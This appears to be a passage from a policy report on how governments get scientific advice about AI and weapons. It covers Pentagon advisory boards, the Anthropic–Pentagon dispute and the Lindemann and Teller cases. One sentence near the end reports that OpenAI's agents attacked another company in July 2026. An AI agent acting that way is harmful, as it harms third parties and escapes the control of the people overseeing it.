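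In January 2026 Hegseth approved a merger of the two into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, said that "indecisive overlapping groups" had delayed results. The new board advises the secretary, his deputy and under secretaries, and the two most senior officers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Appointments had begun by March, when George Washington University announced in *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026) that one of its graduates had joined. The board scheduled a three-day closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, for May, according to the Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

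A single board should be quicker to consult and less likely to repeat work. But two boards with different members could disagree, and a secretary might learn from the disagreement.

The secretary can also drop a board's advice after accepting it. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed. One was that AI should be reliable, with clearly defined uses and testing for those uses. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles and directs officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts.

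Michael's office is now involved in several of these channels. It set up the new board and placed the latest order for JASON's support. It also sponsors a committee at the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory institution, that planned an August 2025 workshop on AI models other than language models (National Academies, *Workshop Session on Transformative S&T for the Department of Defense*, 2025). An under secretary who disliked outside advice could weaken all three at once.

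### Federally funded research centres

The Pentagon also funds several permanent research centres run by non-profit organisations and universities. It chooses the organisation, which then hires the analysts. These centres are generally not allowed to make products or compete with companies for ordinary contracts. In return, the government gives them long-term work and access to classified information and companies' confidential data.

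Research centres such as RAND's operate on a much larger scale than JASON. Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reported that one of RAND's centres had won a $452.5 million order for research, modelling, simulations and wargames. JASON's latest order is worth less than 2 per cent of that, although RAND's may well cover more years. A centre with hundreds of security-cleared staff can quickly assign someone to an urgent question if an existing contract covers it.

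The analysts have little reason to favour an AI company, but they have a reason to please the Pentagon. Officials can renew a centre's contract without competition, as the Air Force did with a MITRE contract, according to GovCon Wire. The Pentagon is also introducing a framework to measure how well its laboratories and research centres perform, according to *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, a government announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The framework could expose weak work, but it could also make the centres more cautious about giving bad news to the people who assess them.

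### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* named them and their companies:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI
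- Bob McGrew of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer

The executives joined a new unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. The Army recruited them itself and made them lieutenant colonels without the years of service that the rank normally requires. They were to take a short officers' course and a fitness test.

Three more executives joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reported that the Navy wanted a similar scheme.

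The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) said that the officers would work part-time as senior advisers on "targeted projects". The Army took a while to define this work. Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps'* (2025) expressed doubt about the unit's purpose in its headline, and Defense One (2025) reported in July that the officers still had no assignments. Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, said that the officers would not make purchasing decisions and that the Army did not want to favour any company. Army lawyers would decide what counted as a conflict of interest.

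The Army's account of the conflict-of-interest rules changed. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (June 2025) reported that the first four executives would not step aside from business dealings with the Pentagon. A year later, the Army told DefenseScoop (2026) that they had to step aside from any matter affecting their financial interests. Federal law already required nearly the same, because reserve officers on training duty count as special government employees, as Sacks did.

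DefenseScoop also quoted an official who described "very tight guardrails" and gave Sankar as the example. The official said Sankar could not work on AI programmes as a reserve officer, but had been very helpful on how the Army manages talented people. The Army properly kept a leading technologist from one of its main AI suppliers away from AI work, so it could not draw on his expertise in AI. His advice on personnel may have been excellent, but many other people could have given it.

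Supporters of part-time commissions think the Army needs people with first-hand knowledge of modern software. In the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), one supporter described leaders who could "evaluate a technical architecture in the morning and advise a general in the afternoon". Such people rarely want a full-time military career, and a part-time commission lets them keep their civilian jobs. Officers who would ignore a consultant may also listen to someone in uniform.

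Critics object that the executives' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts, as The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* noted. A ban on making purchases does not fully resolve this conflict of interest. An adviser who persuades a general that the Army needs a certain kind of system helps every company that sells one, and may learn things about the Army's plans that competitors would pay to know. Stepping aside works better for a decision about a named contract than for a general conversation about the future of warfare. There is no public evidence that any of the officers has misused the position, and little evidence of what the Army has gained.

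### When the adviser is also the supplier

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available on the US military's classified systems, according to Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics*. The military had used it in the raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

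On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had until that Friday to give the military unrestricted access. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the threats included declaring the company a "supply chain risk" and using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it adapt its model. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called these two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

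Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly technical. He said that autonomous weapons needed proper guardrails, "which don't exist today" (quoted in Security Management). He later told an interviewer that their reliability was "not there yet", but that Anthropic did not categorically oppose them. According to Amodei, quoted in Deseret News (2026), the company had offered to develop prototypes with the Pentagon in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. He said the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology.

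The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in either of the disputed uses and wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", so that a company's restrictions could not endanger critical operations. He did not respond to the technical point by claiming that Claude was reliable enough. SecurityWeek noted that officials had not explained how they wanted to use Claude.

Anthropic was therefore mostly arguing about what the model could safely do, and the Pentagon about who should decide. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for leaving the decision to government, because a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a lawful operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But a government with the authority to decide could still put an unreliable model in a weapon.

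The talks failed on 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that within hours the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had secured the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more. OpenAI stood to gain a contract, so its agreement is weak evidence about whether any model was ready for autonomous weapons.

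Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because it went against the company's immediate financial interest, and because the company knew better than anyone how Claude failed in testing. But Anthropic also had reasons of its own to give the warning, since it sells itself as the careful AI company and would have shared the blame if a weapon running Claude had killed the wrong people. The Pentagon knew much more about the weapons, the targets and how many errors a commander could accept.

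A sandbox trial would have combined these two kinds of knowledge, but it would have needed an independent judge. The Pentagon has an office for testing weapons in realistic conditions, though Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, exists to give soldiers AI tools "at speed and scale" (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026), so it would not be the best judge of whether to wait. CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, but it has little experience of combat. JASON had the necessary security clearances and had warned about this problem in 2017.

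The government's own research plans lend Amodei some support. DARPA and the National Science Foundation are working with CAISI on a programme called AI Forge, which NSF says should make AI "significantly more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings". This suggests that the agencies do not think current models are reliable enough for every use. But only a test of a particular weapon could settle whether Claude was good enough for it.

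### Britain's defence laboratory

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a large laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Most of its several thousand staff are civil servants recruited for their technical skills. They have clearances, know the armed forces' equipment and do not sell AI models. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI.

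AISI and Dstl have different expertise. Suppose AISI found that a new model could write a detailed plan for attacking a base with drones. Both organisations could assess the threat without having to rely on the opinion of the model's developer. AISI's staff could say how often the model produced such a plan and how easily a user could get around the safeguards, and Dstl's staff could say whether the plan would work and whether the base could defend itself.

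This arrangement also has weaknesses. Civil service pay makes it hard to keep people whom AI companies want to hire. Both organisations answer to ministers, who may prefer some findings to others. Because much defence work is secret, outsiders have little chance of spotting mistakes in it.

### How the channels compare

The ratings below are rough, and the speeds assume that the people already have their clearances and contracts.

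| Channel | Independence | Access to secrets | Current knowledge of frontier AI | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | High, since it picks its own members | High | Good on methods, weaker on the newest models | Months for a study |
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | Limited, since the secretary picks the members | High in closed meetings | Depends on the members | Weeks or months |
| Federally funded research centres | High from companies, lower from the Pentagon | High | Uneven | Days for a quick answer, months for a study |
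| Detachment 201 | Low on matters close to the officers' companies | Depends on the task | High | Days |
| The supplier | Low | Limited to its own work for the military | Highest, for its own models | Hours |
| Dstl with AISI | High from companies, lower from ministers | High at Dstl | High at AISI | Days, if AISI has already tested the model |

Detachment 201 looks fast in the table only because its officers are already commissioned. Adding a new officer takes about six months, even after the Army shortened the process, according to Ground News' *US Army Commissions Second Cohort of Tech Executives Into Innovation Unit*.

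A commander who must decide by the next morning whether to shut down a misbehaving model will almost certainly call the company that made it, but will also need someone independent to question the company's engineers.

JASON could supply such people more easily than most groups, because its members already have clearances and a secure place to work. But they would need to advise by telephone within hours rather than write a report over a summer.

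## What happened when leaders relied on one scientist?

Leaders who relied on one scientist got quick answers and a sharp critic of their own departments, but also confident estimates that other scientists thought were badly wrong. The best-known example is Frederick Lindemann, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill during the Second World War. Edward Teller, who promoted the X-ray laser to Ronald Reagan's officials in the 1980s, is a less clear example because Reagan's government heard from many other people. The well-known accounts of both cases are partly wrong.

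### The quarrel over radar

Lindemann was a professor of physics at Oxford and a close friend of Churchill. In 1935 his rival, the chemist Henry Tizard, became chairman of the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence, which the Air Ministry set up to look for ways of stopping enemy bombers. Its other members included the physicist Patrick Blackett and the physiologist A. V. Hill. According to the RAF Museum's *Journal 41*, the committee brought senior officers and government scientists much closer together.

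The committee made radar its priority. Lindemann joined it with Churchill's support and pressed for his own ideas, such as dropping bombs or mines on enemy aircraft. Blackett and Hill resigned in protest, and the ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann. Britain had a working chain of radar stations by the time German bombers came in 1940.

Lindemann and Tizard appear to have disagreed more about priorities than about whether radar would work, although some accounts say that Lindemann opposed it. The main source for their quarrel is *Science and Government*, lectures that the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow gave at Harvard in 1960. In a 1962 reply to his critics, reported by The Harvard Crimson, Snow conceded that Lindemann may have recognised radar's importance from the start. Snow still thought that Lindemann had almost fatally held radar back by giving top priority to his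 own gimmicks.

In 1936 Lindemann was one member of a committee, and his patron, Churchill, was out of office, so the other members could defeat him. That changed in May 1940, when Churchill became Prime Minister. Tizard was then the most senior scientific adviser employed by the government, and Lindemann had no official position. But Tizard soon realised that his authority had gone, and he resigned within three weeks.

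Snow called this "court politics", which he defined as "attempts to exert power through a man who possesses a concentration of power", according to The Washington Times (2013). He thought Churchill and Lindemann were the purest example of it. They made all scientific decisions together, and Churchill sent away people who complained about Lindemann's influence.

### The Butt Report

In the summer of 1941, Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell that year, did Churchill a great service. RAF crews flying over Germany at night were reporting that they had found and bombed their targets. The RAF had begun to fit cameras to its bombers, and Lindemann had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant who worked for him, compare 633 of the photographs with the crews' claims.

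The photographs came from raids in June and July 1941. Among aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Even these figures overstated the force's accuracy, because they left out crews who did not claim to have reached the target.

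The report, circulated on 18 August 1941, showed that Bomber Command could not hit railways and factories at night, and it made the case for better navigation equipment. Senior RAF commanders said its statistics were faulty. An adviser without Churchill's backing would have struggled to get such an unwelcome finding taken seriously.

The Air Staff, who planned the RAF's operations, responded with a plan to bomb whole towns. They started from the German attack on Coventry in November 1940, which had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. By their measure, activity in the city had fallen by 63 per cent the next morning and taken 35 days to recover. They supposed that six such attacks over six months would put a town beyond hope of recovery. They then worked out what it would take to attack 43 German towns, with 15 million people, on that scale every month:

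- One ton for every 800 people came to 18,750 tons a month.
- They assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would attack the target, so the bombers had to take off with 75,000 tons.
- A squadron of 16 bombers, flying 100 sorties a month with three tons each, could carry 300 tons, so the plan needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers.

In September 1941 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months. Churchill doubted it, and objected to placing "unbounded confidence" in bombing and still more to "expressing that confidence in terms of arithmetic". He pointed out that before the war the authorities had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties, but had never needed more than 6,000. He still kept the plan to build as large a bomber force as possible.

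This exchange matters for judging Lindemann because the Air Staff had devised a plan to bomb towns, with its own elaborate calculation, six months before he wrote his famous paper.

### The calculation in the dehousing paper

By early 1942 Bomber Command was in trouble. It had lost 37 of 400 aircraft on one night in November, and Churchill had ordered it to save its strength for the spring. The Navy wanted more aircraft to protect shipping. On 14 February the Air Ministry issued a new directive for attacks on German towns, but the government was still arguing about how much of the war effort to put into them. On 30 March Lindemann sent Churchill a one-page minute, now known as the dehousing paper. It reasoned as follows:

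1. Studies of raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere showed that one ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A bomber could expect to fly about 14 sorties with three tons each, so it would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime.
3. Each bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. More than 22 million Germans lived in 58 towns of over 100,000 people, which should be easy to find and hit with modern equipment.
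5. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on the 58 towns, most of the inhabitants would lose their homes.
6. People seemed to mind losing a home more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull had shown signs of strain with a tenth of its houses demolished, and the RAF could do ten times as much harm to each German town. This would "break the spirit of the people".

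The calculation can be reconstructed as 10,000 bombers dropping 40 tons each, which makes 400,000 tons, and half of that is 200,000 tons. At 100 to 200 people per ton, that would make 20 to 40 million people homeless in towns with 22 million inhabitants. The upper figure is impossible because the third step wrongly assumes that every ton makes the same number of people homeless. If one ton makes 100 people homeless, 40 tons make fewer than 4,000 homeless, because many later bombs fall on houses already in ruins.

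The fifth step is odd for a different reason. Lindemann assumed that half of all bombs would land in built-up areas, even though his own assistant had found seven months earlier that only one crew in four over Germany got within five miles of its target. He was relying on new equipment, particularly a radio navigation system called Gee, and a town is much easier to hit than a factory. But he did not give Churchill a range of results in case the equipment worked less well than he expected.

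The sixth step had the least evidence behind it. Lindemann's office was using figures from scientists who had not finished their work. In February Butt had written to one of them, the anatomist Solly Zuckerman, to ask what the figures for casualties, bomb tonnage and housing density meant (Butt (1942), in *Letter, D.M.B. Butt to SZ, 24/2/42*). The survey of Birmingham and Hull by Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal, *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), is dated 8 April, nine days after Lindemann's minute. It found anxiety but no mass antisocial behaviour, and no measurable effect on health in either town.

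Lindemann may not have seen this as a problem. Bernal (1961), in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61*, recalled that Lindemann took Birmingham's resilience as a reason to bomb German cities much more heavily. That inference is possible, but the survey could not support it, because no British town had been bombed on the scale he proposed. Someone who expected the Germans to hold out could have cited the same survey.

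### The objections of Tizard and Blackett

Tizard, who was still advising the government, answered with a memorandum on 20 April. The official programme came to 8,804 bombers, of which 689 would go to Coastal Command. From experience, he expected the factories to deliver only 85 per cent of the rest, or about 7,000. He also noted that 14 sorties was a bomber's whole expected life. On Lindemann's figures, Britain would therefore use up all the new bombers by the middle of 1943 and be left with a force no larger than it already had. Correcting for both points halved the tonnage.

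Tizard then questioned how accurate the bombing would be. The navigation aid Gee had a limited range, and he predicted that the Germans would eventually learn to jam it. He did not expect newer radar aids until April 1943, and thought it unsafe to assume that more than a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets.

| | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | about 7,000 |
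| Tons of bombs carried | 400,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 50% | at most 25% |
| Tons landing on the 58 towns | 200,000 | at most 50,000 |

Tizard's figure is a quarter of Lindemann's. Blackett, by then the Navy's director of operational research, thought Lindemann's estimate was six times too high, according to Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*.

Tizard concluded that the bombing would be three or four times as heavy as the raids on Hull and Birmingham. He expected it to do great damage but not to decide the war by the middle of 1943. He told the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with bombing German towns. But he thought it could be decisive only with the 4,000 front-line bombers the Air Staff had asked for, and feared that Britain might "lose the war in other ways" if it tried with fewer.

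Lindemann replied that Tizard had taken his figures too literally. He said he had used a round 10,000 partly to save Churchill from doing arithmetic, and that even Tizard's tonnage would have "catastrophic" effects. Busy leaders do need round numbers, but Lindemann had rounded up. He also didn't tell Churchill how far the conclusion depended on the guesses behind it, which was what Churchill most needed to know.

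Sinclair and Portal found the paper "simple, clear and convincing", but told Churchill that it would hold only if the factories built the bombers, the bombers survived 13 or 14 sorties, half the bombs hit, and nobody diverted the force to other work. Tizard found nearly the same weak points. He treated these conditions as forecasts and asked how likely they were, while Sinclair and Portal, who wanted the policy, treated them as targets to meet.

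In April the government asked a High Court judge, Sir John Singleton, for an independent opinion on what bombing could achieve in six, 12 and 18 months. He reported on 20 May that he could not establish how much the German raids had harmed British production or morale, so he had nothing to measure the British plan against. He hoped for good results but thought much depended on Russia. The head of the Navy quoted the report in support of his own case, and Portal said it proved nothing. Singleton was independent, but he had no technical means of deciding which expert was right.

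### What the bombing achieved

Snow told his Harvard audience that the postwar bombing survey had found Lindemann's estimate ten times too high, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. People still repeat the figure, but its origin is doubtful. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*, told Lindemann's biographer that the figure came from a lecture by Blackett, and that the American survey's report on housing did not mention an overestimate by Lindemann. Blackett may have had good grounds for the figure, but he was one of the two main critics of the original paper.

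Lindemann's forecast can still be tested roughly. The American survey estimated that about 7.5 million Germans had lost their homes by the end of the war, when the RAF alone had dropped far more than 200,000 tons of bombs on German towns. Lindemann had expected 200,000 tons to leave at least 20 million homeless by 1943. He badly overestimated both the damage each ton would do, which Tizard had hardly questioned, and how many tons the RAF would drop by then. German morale suffered but did not break, and arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944.

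Tizard said after the war that the bombing had used more British manpower than the damage justified. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough went further in *Salesmen in Power*, his 1961 Spectator review of Snow, repeating an officer's claim that the bombing had added six months to the war. That claim is hearsay, and neither judgement settles whether the bombing was a mistake. It also kept German fighters, guns and men away from the Russian front, and we can't know how the war would have gone if the aircraft had been used over the Atlantic instead.

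### Snow's argument and the replies to it

Snow argued from the case that a lone scientist among non-scientists is dangerous however wise he is, and that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again". He did not base this rule on Lindemann's mistakes, because they would only show the danger of choosing a bad adviser. In his view, a few leaders make the most serious choices in secret, without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, concluded from Snow that leaders need enough scientific education to follow an argument and several people around them who can explain it.

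Snow's version of the dispute is less reliable than his general point. Jardine quotes him as saying everyone agreed that bombing was not worth concentrating on if Tizard's figures were right, but Lindemann plainly disagreed. The minute of 30 March also contains neither the instruction to the RAF to aim at working-class houses nor the promise to destroy half of all houses in the large towns, both of which Jardine relays as part of the paper.

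The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, made the most important objection to the rule. He argued that Lindemann had power because Churchill listened to him, and that no constitution can stop a prime minister from having a confidant. Toulmin saw a strong case for a scientific equivalent of the military's general staff, which could make collective recommendations. But a leader could still ignore them, and sometimes ought to consult a trusted person instead of submitting to a committee. Toulmin thought Churchill's misjudgement of Lindemann was a greater part of the tragedy than Lindemann's mistakes about bombing.

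A second reply is that the policy would probably have gone ahead without Lindemann. The Air Staff had planned it, and the directive came six weeks before his minute. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, also found only slight differences between Lindemann's estimate of the bomb tonnage needed for decisive damage and one by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander. Lindemann's contribution was to endorse an existing policy when it was losing support, in terms a prime minister could grasp quickly, and that may have been enough to save it.

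Snow accepted that the bombing policy won partly because its opponents had "nothing so simple and unified" to put in its place, and Barraclough agreed. Leaders will often take a plan from one adviser when another offers only objections. But Barraclough doubted Snow's suggestion that more scientists in government would help much, since many non-scientists had seen through the policy, and more scientists would not have prevented the Suez invasion of 1956. Tizard's manner may also have hurt his case. *Boffins at War* (1965), The Spectator's review of his biography, noted that the word "wrong" kept recurring in his papers.

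### Teller and the X-ray laser

Edward Teller, a theoretical physicist, had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb and to found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In the early 1980s the laboratory was working on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Thin rods around a bomb would emit beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed them, and the beams might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Roy Woodruff, an associate director, was responsible for the programme. Teller was not, but he knew influential people in Washington.

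On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction six days later. He wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely, and to add that the laser was not ready for engineering. He did not send it because the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not do so.

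A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The design was mainly theoretical, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion. In a draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He estimated that even the original, weaker design would need about $150 million a year for several years to reach its planned brightness, and several billion dollars more to become a weapon. Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either.

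GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an inquiry by the investigative arm of Congress, reports that Woodruff then briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left him nothing in writing. Woodruff also saw Keyworth, but he never reached McFarlane or William Casey, the CIA director, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed in April 1985. Some of Wood's figures came from test results that the laboratory itself later found to be wrong.

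Batzel gave different reasons for objecting to the letters. He said Keyworth was a physicist who knew that Teller was a "technical optimist" and would allow for it. That was fair about Keyworth, but Nitze, McFarlane and Casey were not physicists. Batzel objected to the Nitze letter because it discussed money, a subject that was supposed to go through the Department of Energy. He could have asked Woodruff to cut the budget paragraph and send the rest.

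Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 and later filed a grievance. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* reported his claim that the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status. It also reported that the University of California, which ran Livermore, had promised him a suitable job. Energy Secretary John Herrington said he favoured freedom of expression inside the laboratory but warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

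### What the inquiries found

The GAO inquiry found that the laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff himself, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff sent officials a memorandum saying that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, though he added that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. GAO also asked scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and their answers differed.

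But GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones, without trying to determine whether anyone's claims were technically correct. That comparison can show whether Teller departed from the laboratory's position, but not whether the whole laboratory was too optimistic. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), Representative Pete Stark called the report inaccurate, misleading and biased, and GAO refused to retract it.

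The Department of Energy had already commissioned two inquiries of its own. The investigators concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. One investigator was a former director of Livermore, and the other was a former president of Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory. The officials Teller and Wood had briefed said they did not feel misled, but this is also weak evidence, because people who had been successfully misled would say the same.

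The American Physical Society, the professional body for physicists, provided the outside technical review that these inquiries lacked. Its study group had access to classified information and published its findings on laser and particle-beam weapons in April 1987. It concluded that the government needed at least a decade of intensive research before it could make an informed decision about them. It also found that researchers had yet to confirm many of the basic physical ideas behind X-ray lasers. Woodruff had tried to write something close to this in 1983. The programme ended in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

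### How far Teller shaped Reagan's decision

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to make nuclear missiles useless. The physicist Edward Teller had known Reagan since the 1960s and had met him at the White House in September 1982 to argue for the X-ray laser. Their acquaintance and that meeting do not show that Teller talked Reagan into the programme.

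Teller's letters and Wood's briefing all came after the speech, so they may have affected budgets and arms talks but not the original decision. Reagan had for years disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and a 1979 visit to the military's air defence headquarters had impressed on him that the country could not stop even one missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged him in February 1983. Teller's enthusiasm probably helped persuade Reagan that defence was possible, but the speech did not mention the X-ray laser, and Reagan later stressed that he wanted a non-nuclear defence.

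The White House also heard about the laser from people other than Teller. The GAO inquiry found that Livermore's programme leader had briefed a panel of the White House Science Council in June 1982 and again in February 1983, with Woodruff present both times. Between the two briefings, the laboratory's target date for the first design slipped by a few years. Few technical experts had a say in the speech, and Keyworth learned of it only days in advance. In this case, the larger failure may have been that Reagan consulted too few scientists.

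### How reliance on one adviser goes wrong

The two cases suggest five ways this kind of advice can fail, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Mechanism | Evidence from Lindemann | Evidence from Teller |
|---|---|---|
| Private access | His minute went to Churchill, while Tizard sent his reply to Lindemann and Sinclair | McFarlane received Teller's letter but no correction |
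| No independent check | The only outside inquiry was by a judge | Teller and his main critic both worked at Livermore |
| Advice beyond the adviser's field | A physicist predicted when civilians would lose heart | A theorist declared a weapon ready for engineering |
| Blocked dissent | Snow recalled that people called Tizard a defeatist | Batzel held back two letters |
| A stake in the answer | Little in 1942 | Good results helped the laboratory he had co-founded to win money |

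Private access did harm mainly because it was unequal. Lindemann's minute was hardly secret, since Churchill circulated it to his Defence Committee, and Tizard found its errors within three weeks. But Tizard sent his criticism to Lindemann himself and to a minister who wanted the policy. Teller could write to anyone in Washington, while Woodruff needed his director's consent. A rule that any written rebuttal goes to everyone who received the original advice would have helped in both cases.

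The lack of an independent check is the best supported of the five. A competent person with a day to spare and no interest in the result could easily find mistakes such as counting bombs that land on houses already destroyed. Singleton was not competent to make such a check, and the Livermore scientists who were competent were not independent. Even if Batzel had let Woodruff send his letters, Nitze would have had two opinions from one laboratory and no good way to choose between them.

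Advice beyond an adviser's field is harder to spot because it often comes with advice within that field. Five of the six steps in Lindemann's minute are numerical, and the last is a claim about human nature, which physicists are not specially qualified to make. A reader who has just followed the arithmetic can easily trust the conclusion as much. Teller made a subtler error. He told GAO that the basic scientific question was whether such a laser could work at all, and that only "engineering" remained after a successful test, but for the people who had to build the laser, the engineering was most of the problem.

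The Teller case is much stronger evidence of blocked dissent than the Tizard case, because both sides accept that Batzel did not want the letters sent. The evidence about Tizard comes mostly from the recollections of Snow, who admired him. Tizard lost the argument, but his objections were heard. His memorandum reached senior people, the Navy went on opposing the policy for months, and the government ordered an inquiry.

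Lindemann had no financial stake in bombing, so his case shows that an adviser can be badly wrong without a conflict of interest. Livermore did have a stake, because promising reports about the laser had helped it win federal funding, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Teller had believed in strong weapons programmes all his life and may well have written the same letters without that incentive. The stake better explains why the laboratory's management had little reason to correct him.

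### What a trusted adviser does well

Lindemann also ran a small statistical branch that reported to Churchill from outside the normal government machinery. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, he and his staff quantified a wide range of major issues and criticised the departments' data, including estimates of the size of the German air force. He was sometimes wrong, as when he doubted that Germany was building a large long-range rocket before V-2 rockets hit London in 1944. Even so, departments have a reason to take more care with their figures if they expect someone to check them.

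A committee of departments would have struggled to do much of this, because each department had its own figures to defend. Lindemann could ask an awkward question, insist on an answer and explain it to Churchill in a page. Churchill trusted him enough to accept bad news about the RAF, on which he had placed great hopes. A leader in an emergency needs an adviser like that, especially when the official experts all give the same reassuring account.

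Lindemann did his best work testing other people's claims against evidence, as in the Butt Report, and his worst making his own forecasts. Churchill gave him a staff to check government departments' figures but assigned nobody to check Lindemann's.

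## What has happened when AI decisions turned on a few people's advice?

A few people with access to Donald Trump have helped change two important US decisions on AI since 2025. In May 2026 he postponed an executive order on testing frontier models after a call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and signed a slightly weaker version 12 days later. In July 2025 he dropped restrictions on selling an Nvidia chip to China, days after meeting Nvidia's chief executive. A different kind of dependence arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company and only OpenAI had the records needed to explain why.

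Historians can read what Lindemann and Teller wrote, but much of the account of the two US decisions comes from unnamed officials and industry figures, some of whom probably wanted a particular version published. Draft orders, company filings and public statements are more reliable, and in places they contradict the unnamed sources.

### The order on testing frontier models

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos to the public, because hackers could have used it to find security flaws. The company shared the model with the US government and selected companies so they could fix their software first. The White House then spent weeks drafting an order that would let federal agencies test such models early.

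Officials disagreed about who should do the testing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a contest between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, which wanted CAISI to keep the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media.

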